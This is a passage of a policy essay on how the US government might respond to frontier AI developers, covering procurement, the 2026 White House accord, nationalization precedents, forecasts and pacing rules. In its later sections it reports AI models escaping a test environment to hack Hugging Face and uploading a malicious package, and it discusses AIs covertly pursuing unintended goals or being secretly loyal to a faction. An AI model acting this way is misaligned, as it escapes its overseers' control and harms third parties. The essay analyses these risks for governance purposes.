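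Vice President JD Vance made a version of this argument in Paris in February 2025. He said that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. The same question applies when the incumbent asks for an exemption. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance has continued to favour working with AI companies over regulating them. In 2025 David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that other leading developers would replace one that failed. His reasoning holds only while those other developers exist.

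Cooperation can also favour incumbents. In August 2026, a White House meeting between officials and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia produced a voluntary framework for advanced models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the framework private and that smaller laboratories objected. This secrecy makes it hard for companies that weren't at the meeting to prepare to meet the framework's standards.

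Special status could also look like a political favor. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation does not show that OpenAI bought anything. But the government could much more easily show that OpenAI had earned special status if it had published its criteria and held an open competition.

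### How a government would buy from several vendors

An agency that wanted help with export-licence applications, for example, would describe the task and invite bids. It would test each model on old applications whose correct outcomes the agency knew but the developers had never seen. It could then pay two or three suppliers for a trial in a working office, compare their errors, costs and need for supervision, and buy the best while keeping a second supplier under contract. Because models improve quickly, it would repeat the contest often.

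The Pentagon has two main ways to sign such deals. An ordinary contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long set of rules on matters such as competition, costs and intellectual property. An "other transaction", often used for a prototype, is exempt from most of those rules, so the Pentagon and the company can negotiate terms much as two private businesses would.

*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) examines why companies might prefer the second route. Bowne, a military lawyer, surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms, then interviewed some of them. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its traditional contracts. They wanted quick awards, room to negotiate and the freedom to revise a product as they went, which suits machine learning better than a fixed specification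 does. Because Bowne finished the work in February 2023, his results apply more to AI firms in general than to today's few leading developers. The results suggest that the Pentagon can remove much of what deters companies without giving any one of them special treatment.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to build tools for uses including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting", and tools based on these prototypes now run on classified networks. This account comes from *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

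The Pentagon followed with its classified-network agreements of 1 May 2026. MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026) lists seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, though the White House later counted eight. The agreements cover "lawful operational use". A developer can therefore get its model onto classified networks through a contract that its competitors can also win, without claiming to have built AGI. Putting a model on those networks is different from receiving classified data to train commercial products.

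Biddle's documents also show that these companies are no longer ordinary suppliers. All four 2025 agreements call for information to flow both ways, and Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told him that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department. A fifth company would struggle to match what the first four had learned about military users. Federal law adds to their advantage. If the Pentagon chose a prototype's maker competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can award that maker the production contract without a new competition, so a single competition could settle years of purchases. A government that wanted open competition would hold another one before production, even where the law did not require it.

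### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord applies the same preference for cooperation to safety. The companies promise to check themselves, and the government adds no regulatory requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. On 3 December the companies and the president's task force agreed on dates for these layers.

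| Layer of control | What the companies agreed to do, and when |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and someone fixes the problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
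| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The companies could meet all these dates before any auditor reports a result because, as Stan notes, none of them is a deadline for finishing an audit. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the controls must also cover "critical areas". Faisal (2026) observes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined those areas.

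The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a date. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text mentions future laws only as something that may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed but called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

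The government could still apply informal pressure. In October the task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", although they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Some of them have power through their other jobs. Emil Michael, who is setting up a system for laboratories to report incidents, is a defence undersecretary, and his department buys from several signatories. Andrew Ferguson's Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive the public. But a company that had promised only to "aim" for a board meeting could easily defend itself.

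The accord also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection, which have agreements for the military's classified networks but did not sign it. Anthropic and Meta signed it but were not among the seven companies in the May announcement. (The December statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI.) To apply the four layers to every model it uses for secret work, the government would have to write them into its contracts.

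### What ordinary purchasing could miss

A buyer sees only what a company chooses to sell. A developer whose best model was speeding up its own research might keep that model in-house, and no contest over export licences or satellite images would reveal it. Defenders of ordinary purchasing can reply that the government may test for dangerous abilities without granting favours, as the June 2026 executive order allows for cyber skills. This is a good reply if companies cooperate, but it does not cover a model that a developer declines to show. Narayanan himself exempts recursive self-improvement from his framework.

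The administration's conduct supports the objection. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), it took office determined to leave AI alone, but fifteen months later it was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the strongest new models, after Anthropic had withheld one, Mythos, from the public for safety reasons. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in O'Brien (2026), welcomed the June order but complained that the White House had "belatedly discovered" the need for safeguards it had dismantled. Officials learned from a product's abilities that purchasing rules were not enough, and they did not need a declaration of AGI to change course, which is part of what opponents of special status argue.

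Security is harder to improve through purchasing. A contract can specify how a supplier protects the copy of a model that runs on a government network, but thieves could take the same model from the company's own servers. The government could offer warnings and technical help to every developer whose models passed a published threshold of ability, so protection would not depend on favour or on a claim of AGI. Companies could still refuse expensive precautions. The accord's four layers offer little help against theft, since they mostly concern what a model might do.

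Contracting with several companies answers the objection about dependence on one supplier better than it answers the others. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic and labelled it a supply-chain risk, it could still sign with seven other companies. Those seven are not fully independent of one another, since Nvidia is one of them and supplies chips to others in the group. And if one developer pulled far ahead, the government could replace it for routine work but not for tasks that only its system could do.

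## The case for taking public control of the work

Supporters of public control argue that it is dangerous for a country to depend on one irreplaceable company. If the country's defence requires something that only that company's system can do, the company's owners gain a power that private people should not have, and special status would add to it. They want the government to take charge of the work, or at least to decide when to train the system and how to use it.

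The best-known version of the argument is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who also invests in AI, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) notes. He presented the argument mainly as a prediction that there would be some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, once officials recognised superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) as a decisive military technology. But he also thought such a project was the only sane option.

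### A company against a foreign intelligence service

Security is Aschenbrenner's strongest argument, because theft of a model's weights would erase any lead. He thought a private company probably could not stop Chinese intelligence officers whose first priority was stealing them. Adequate protection would require help from American intelligence agencies, extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure rooms, limits on leaving the job and physical defence of the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the frontier laboratories as already "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", but warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

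In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, and the public evidence only partly supports his prediction. The House Homeland Security Committee's findings concern distillation, and guarding the data centre would not stop that while the company kept selling access.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that the government could also protect several companies without merging them, by providing strong security to each or requiring it by law. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. The threat of espionage is therefore a good reason for compulsory security standards,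 but a weaker one for a single national project.

### Who should command the system

Aschenbrenner also compared private control of superintelligence with letting a chief executive command nuclear weapons. He thought the head of a laboratory could plausibly overthrow the American government, and would not need the staff's cooperation because AI would have replaced most employees. Courts, elections and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, but the special governance structures of AI companies, he wrote, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He was apparently referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

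He did not trust regulation to fill the gap. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, he expected the situation to change every week for a year, too fast for officials who write safety standards. He thought competing companies would hesitate to slow down alone, whereas a single project could give up part of its lead to solve a safety problem. He admitted he wasn't confident the government would run such a project competently.

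A democratic argument from the left reaches a similar conclusion without relying on competition with China. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026), a journalist who covers national security, calls control of AI a question of sovereignty that "the people must win". He wants the government to take the companies and pay their owners nothing. Readers had mistaken an earlier column of his for a bailout proposal, partly because France paid heavily for the industries it nationalized in the 1980s. He cites a bill that Anthropic is promoting, which by his account would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Companies would presumably still face ordinary lawsuits below those thresholds, but Ackerman fairly objects that a company should not choose how much danger the public must accept.

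Adam Thierer objects in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the free-market R Street Institute, that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control, and he implies that governments should reject them. Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception, since the United States has kept them under public control and few people regret it. Aschenbrenner points out that private companies help make parts of these weapons but are never allowed to possess a complete one.

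However, the democratic argument doesn't settle who should own the model. Congress could decide by law what a private company may build and sell, and voters might have more influence over a regulated company than over a secret military programme.

### Four degrees of control

A government can take control of the work without buying or seizing the company. The four main forms of control, from weakest to strongest, give the government different powers and liabilities.

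| Form | Who owns the model | Who decides on its use | Who is liable for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalization | The company | The company, within limits that officials set | The company, unless a contract or statute protects it |
| Government-led consortium | The companies, the government or both, depending on their agreement | The government for training and military use; the companies may control civilian products | Whoever accepts liability in the agreement |
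| Government-owned plant run by a contractor | The government | The government; the contractor manages the daily work | The government, if it offers an indemnity |
| Outright ownership | The government | The government | The government, as far as Congress lets people sue it |

Soft nationalization is government control that builds up through contracts, security rules and oversight while the company stays privately owned. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in mid-2026, expects this control to grow in stages. Officials would first demand information, such as test results and the location of large computing clusters. They would then require permission for some training runs or releases. Later they would bring the company into classified development and give it priority for chips and power. The article considers a formal takeover likely only if these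 measures fail or a crisis occurs.

The paper concludes that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States. In 2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the alarm, and Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify a broad restriction. Officials influenced the release of a model they did not own, and nobody could point to a settled rule about who made the final decision.

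Because Anthropic was privately owned, it could still refuse some government work. In its dispute with the Pentagon earlier that year, it accepted lawful national-security uses except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A government that wanted to prevent such refusals would need one of the stronger forms of public control.

Aschenbrenner expected cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government to form something like a joint venture, with the laboratories merging more or less voluntarily. The government's relationship with the companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The government would reserve military uses for itself, and the companies could later develop civilian ones, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. He wanted Congress involved and suggested Senate confirmation for key officials,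 because Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project.

Under outright ownership, a public agency would employ the researchers and hold the weights, provided it had the legal power to take them. A minority stake, which Trump was considering by June 2026, would not by itself give the government control over the researchers or the weights.

### DuPont's one-dollar contract

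The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known precedent for a contractor-run plant. In autumn 1942 its director, General Leslie Groves, wanted the chemical company DuPont to design, build and run the plants that would make plutonium. According to *DuPont Company*, a US Energy Department history, he told the company's executives that only DuPont could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on it.

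DuPont hesitated because nuclear reactors were far outside its experience and the project would take technical staff it could hardly spare. After a week of study, its experts estimated that regular production might begin in 1945 if every favourable assumption held, but they rated the odds as poor. The company agreed anyway, and Groves issued a letter of intent on 1 December.

The government paid DuPont's costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, so its leaders refused any profit. They also gave the government all patents from the project and said they did not intend to stay in the atomic weapons business. But they insisted on complete control of the engineering, and the Chicago scientists who had designed the process took a subordinate role.

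In return the government indemnified DuPont, promising to cover its losses and liabilities. Groves explained why in his memoir, quoted in the Isegoria blog post *Ever-present in our thinking* (2025). Insurers spread large risks among many companies, and telling all of them about the plant would have destroyed its secrecy. Even with full information they could not have set a price, because nobody knew how likely an accident was, how far the damage would spread or how many years might pass before workers fell ill. The government created a fund under DuPont's control for claims short of a major catastrophe, but the government had to approve every payment. President Roosevelt initialled a letter describing the arrangement, and DuPont kept a copy.

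DuPont's definitive contract for the Manhattan Project was so secret that it left out the product, the site and the process or referred to them in code. Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records* shows that a separate top-secret letter defined the terms, and that the parties later added 13 supplements and 11 change orders. They could not fully specify the work in advance, and a government hiring an AI developer would have the same difficulty.

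In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement to run the Hanford site in Washington state, and it agreed to stay only until 31 October 1946. The secretary of war pleaded with the company to continue, but DuPont's president declined. General Electric then took over the site, as *Corporate and government overseers* (2017) records. The government could change contractors without losing the plant or the patents because it owned both.

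When the government wanted a hydrogen-bomb plant in 1950, it turned to DuPont again. DuPont demanded full responsibility for the new facilities and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required them. TIME's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the government was meanwhile pursuing three antitrust suits to break DuPont up, so even this work did not exempt the company from competition law.

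The government asked for DuPont's help, and DuPont gave up its profit and its patents. A developer could cite this precedent to argue for the same indemnity against risks that no insurer will cover, but if it wants to keep its model and its profits, it is asking for a much better deal than DuPont got.

### Capital, customers and staff

The Manhattan Project created a new industry, whereas a company that announces AGI already has a model and investors who paid for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project's cost at 0.4% of American GDP, which would be $120 billion in a $30 trillion economy. Buying OpenAI alone, at its valuation of more than $852 billion, would cost about seven times as much. Under Ackerman's approach investors would be paid nothing, but they would then have every reason to fight the government in court.

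DuPont made plutonium for one customer, whereas AI companies sell to businesses and governments around the world. The Cairo Review warns that foreign customers may turn to Chinese open-weight models if Washington can interrupt access to American ones. Public control could weaken the commercial lead that those who favor backing the developer want to protect.

AI researchers can also resign, join a competitor or move abroad. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang say that Chinese nationals would necessarily make up a large fraction of the top researchers on an American project. The vetting and restrictions Aschenbrenner proposes would exclude some of these people and lead others to leave. He appeals to their duty to serve, but a sense of duty influences them less than it did wartime engineers.

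A nationalized laboratory could fall behind if it lost its best researchers or had to answer mainly to bureaucrats. China's experience suggests that this danger is real. The Chinese government has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, yet The Cairo Review finds that Beijing prefers to steer them through procurement, technical standards and the allocation of computing power.

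### Forecasts of a government project

Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy how likely a government-led project was. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, held a three-hour online workshop for the exercise. Participants made their own forecasts, saw one another's reasons, looked at historical data and discussed their differences before giving final figures.

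The question was about a system called AIR-10, which would make leading teams' research on AI algorithms and architectures ten times faster. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which team produced them. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. Most soft nationalization would not meet that definition.

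On average, participants gave a 34% chance that such a project would build the first AIR-10 system, assuming someone in the United States built one by the end of 2035. Their average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%.

| Form of project | Average chance | A reason participants gave against it |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | Rivalry would make cooperation difficult |
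| One private contractor, working voluntarily | 9% | The government would not want to pick a winner |
| One government laboratory throughout | 4% | Government laboratories are far behind in staff and computing power |
| Private project that moves to a government laboratory partway through | 4% | The public and lobbyists would oppose nationalization |
| One company working under legal compulsion | 3% | Companies already want to build the system |

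Historical data suggest a figure higher than 34%. The government led 78% of the very expensive projects in the data but only 23% of the notable AI developments, and a model that weighted five such categories equally produced 59%. Participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing these data but stayed well below 59%. Several thought that AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organise a project. Discussion changed few minds, so the 34% mostly reflects what the 11 participants believed beforehand.

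The forecast also excludes a takeover after a company has finished its model and announced AGI, because officials would not have led the development. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system once someone had built it.

A newer forecast covers a wider range of takeovers but a shorter period. As of October 2025, the 82 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the combined chance at 20% by the end of 2028. The question also counts control of a single AI project. The estimate predates the 2026 disputes over Anthropic's models, which may have made a takeover more likely. Both forecasts are well below the probability implied by Aschenbrenner's confidence that a government project would be under way by 2028.

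### Safeguards inside a single project

If the government did create a single project, it would need ways to stop its own officials from making dangerous mistakes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safeguards based on interviews with experts, but takes no position on whether centralization is wise.

The first is a duty to report dangers. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever computing power rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Staff could dissent through a representative who kept their names secret. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

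Technical staff and leaders could each order an emergency pause. The project could enter a new stage only after showing that it was safe to continue. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding legal authority to approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for the system. Internal auditors would examine how managers handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

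The other safeguards include a unit that would follow rivals' progress and prepare for events such as a theft of the weights, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power. Another unit would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI, perhaps with controls built into chips. The project would also limit the use of AI to speed up its own research. Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders to remain willing to abandon the race if they find they cannot build AGI safely.

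The board matters most, because without its veto the leaders could ignore every warning. But its members would be judging a project that the president might consider vital to national survival, and an act of Congress could not guarantee that they would resist the pressure to let it continue.

### Concentrated power

Forethought asks what would stop a centralized project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power. Because of this risk, its best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, though it calls the overall effect very unclear.

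Competing companies limit one another's power. Each has experts who can recognise a rival's misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also pushes them to sell their best systems, so the rest of society gains some of the same abilities. A single project would have little reason to share its best system, and fewer outsiders could detect an AI secretly loyal to one person or faction. A small group might then use such an AI to seize permanent control of the country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the larger danger that, after a big enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

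Aschenbrenner would answer that the American government already has enough weapons to seize power, that long-established institutions stop it from doing so, and that company executives face no comparable restraint. This is a serious reply, but his own reasoning about companies undermines it. He thought a chief executive could stage a coup without employees' help because AI would have replaced them. AI could also replace the soldiers and civil servants whose refusal to obey illegal orders now protects the public from its government.

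Better design could reduce the danger. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to basic model training and safety tests, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Officials could later repeal that requirement, whereas companies must keep competing to survive, even if officials don't want them to.

Foreign partners might provide a firmer check. Aschenbrenner proposed an alliance like the wartime Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against others without each other's consent. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also examines a collaboration between governments. An ally with a real veto could block misuse even if Congress and the courts failed to, but the United States would have to give up some control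 to that ally.

### How rivals might respond

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that other states would act before an American project succeeded. Satellites could easily find a large compound in the desert, and China would fear both an American monopoly on superintelligence and an American accident. China might plant insiders or hackers to spoil the training, attack the cooling or power supply, or as a last resort fire missiles at the data centre. They use the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction for the resulting standoff, in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance. Burying the data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

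Private ownership might not reassure the Chinese government much. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts have taken Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and its engineers' presence at the NSA, as proof that the US government will not let private values override national security. If a company pulled far ahead while working closely with American intelligence, China might fear it almost as much as an official project. A public programme that openly aimed for a monopoly would still be more provocative, because it would leave no doubt about the US government's intentions.

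The threat of sabotage might discourage such a programme, but it is an unreliable way to keep the peace. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it. Better security could remove both conditions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would risk nuclear escalation. The security Aschenbrenner considers essential could therefore make an attack more violent. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency measures such as inspections to lower that risk, but a government that had taken over the work to keep its secrets would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors.

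## The case for conditions first, or for slowing the work

A government can influence a developer without owning it, by attaching duties to each benefit and withdrawing the benefit if the company neglects them. Supporters of this approach would require the developer to protect its model from theft, admit outside auditors, report serious incidents and limit its use of the system to build a successor. Others think a credible claim of AGI is a reason to slow the developer down, and that public help would add to the danger. The two camps want many of the same rules but disagree about whether a company that follows them should get help to go faster.

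### Support in exchange for duties

In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) propose a deal between the AI industry and the government. Both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and Buchanan now advises companies including Anthropic. They think American developers are reaching the limits of what they can do alone, because they need electricity, foreign researchers and protection from spies. Anthropic has estimated that AI will require 50 gigawatts of new American power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses.

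In return, Buchanan and Collins mostly ask the companies to help the military and intelligence agencies adopt AI, and to help officials understand it. Only companies working directly with the government on national security would have to meet strict security standards, and testing by CAISI would stay voluntary. The deal includes no compulsory audits, no incident reporting and no limit on self-improvement, so a developer could accept it and change little about how it builds models. Buchanan and Collins compare their bargain to the growth of American railways, but that comparison supports heavier duties than they propose, because the government set rules for air brakes and couplings as well as organising laws and permits for construction.

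*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests an exchange in which the developer gives more. The paper studies internal deployment, in which a company uses a model that nobody outside can buy. Before such use, the company would tell selected government agencies what the system can do, how it performed in tests and which safety measures are in place. In return, it could get access to energy and better security. Officials would then learn about models they can't see through ordinary purchasing.

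### Preparing the government to act

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that the government should become capable of regulating advanced AI before it decides how to. They assume that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for proof will start too late.

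They would first have developers report test results and security measures to a federal agency, and have auditors check whether each company had an adequate safety plan and followed it. The law would also protect employees who warned the government of serious dangers. Winter and Bullock argue that reporting need not be a burden, since an abandoned Biden-era rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also favour if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs.

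They want an agency to define which models the rules cover, because definitions written into statutes go out of date. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

*Radical Optionality* comes closest to proposing a bargain in its plan for preventing theft. The government would write voluntary security standards for AI companies, then make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the Pentagon already does with cybersecurity. A developer could ignore the standards, but it would then be ineligible for those grants and contracts.

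"Radical" refers to how much Winter and Bullock would spend. They think a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing could still be worth its cost, given the stakes. But they oppose moratoria and licensing that would require developers to prove a system safe before building it.

Winter and Bullock's advice is less useful to a government that has already received the developer's request, because if institutions take years to build, officials will have to answer with the ones they have. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that policies of this kind, such as transparency laws, "are not enough", although safety advocates had felt that nothing more was possible. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will stop being sufficient if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers appear, so they and Amodei disagree mostly about whether that time has come.

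### Why a credible claim could be a reason to slow down

A system that matched people across most intellectual work could do much of a company's AI research. People who want to slow the work worry that new models would then arrive faster than anyone could test them. Stix and colleagues describe a company that unknowingly gives its AI research to a system that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The system could gather resources while it worked on its successors, and more chips and electricity would leave the company less time to notice.

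In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined their argument that August. It found good evidence that companies are automating their research. In one open-ended project on AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. The institute was less sure how much automation would speed up progress overall, or how dangerous that would be.

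Companies have also lost control of existing systems. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) traced the upload partly to a misconfigured test that had given the model internet access, and partly to the model, which discounted signs that its surroundings were real. A government should be wary of helping a company that cannot reliably contain its present system to build a stronger one, though neither incident shows that AGI would be uncontrollable.

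Dario Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees off teams that advance its models' abilities. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

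The delay is evidence that a leading developer thinks it needs more time, but it has cost the company little so far. Anthropic's current products stayed on sale, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

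OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who had welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, asked AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence can become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improved and people's own abilities grew (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). This would be difficult to turn into a rule, because people cannot agree on whether Astra matches human intelligence and so would struggle to measure how far a later model exceeded it.

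Dave Karpf distrusts such proposals because of who makes them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. A rule that slowed every company could preserve the leader's position, but it could also hurt the leader most, since the leader would reach any threshold first. Either way, Karpf's objection is a reason for a government to write the rule itself.

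In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to work on new AI safety rules, reviving the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting report, which was published on 18 November and written in consultation with four outside experts on technology and governance. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

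The recommendations are not yet binding. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators would need to tighten the definition of recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its successor "without human input". A company could stay outside that definition by having one employee approve each step, even if AI did nearly all the work.

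### How a pacing rule would work

A pacing rule needs a trigger, a measure of what the company must slow down, and a way to enforce it. The Institute for Progress proposes that experts identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making AI safer or helping society withstand its effects. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei would instead tie the trigger to the model, blocking the training or deployment of any model that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

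A rule could limit the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 40% of them for this research. When it crosses the threshold, the rule lowers the limit to 25%, so the developer has to move 15,000 chips to other work. A year later it owns 200,000 chips and may use 50,000 for research, which is 10,000 more than before the rule applied. A limit on the share therefore changes how a company uses its added chips but may not slow its research at all. The Institute for Progress accepts that AI could still improve much faster than today under its version of pacing. To slow the research, a rule would need to limit the number of chips, and lower that limit as better algorithms did more with each one.

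Companies could also relabel their research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might count as safety research, product development or capability research, and the company would know far more about it than the inspector would.

A waiting period is easier to check. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. If each model can help build the next only after the wait, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The wait would hardly matter while companies take months to produce each generation, but it would set a firm limit if AI shortened that time to days. The company could still do research with its older models during the wait.

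In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping the car. He supposes that six more generations would follow once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks. Six 90-day waits would add almost 18 months, giving outside testers a realistic chance to find problems and developers some time to fix them.

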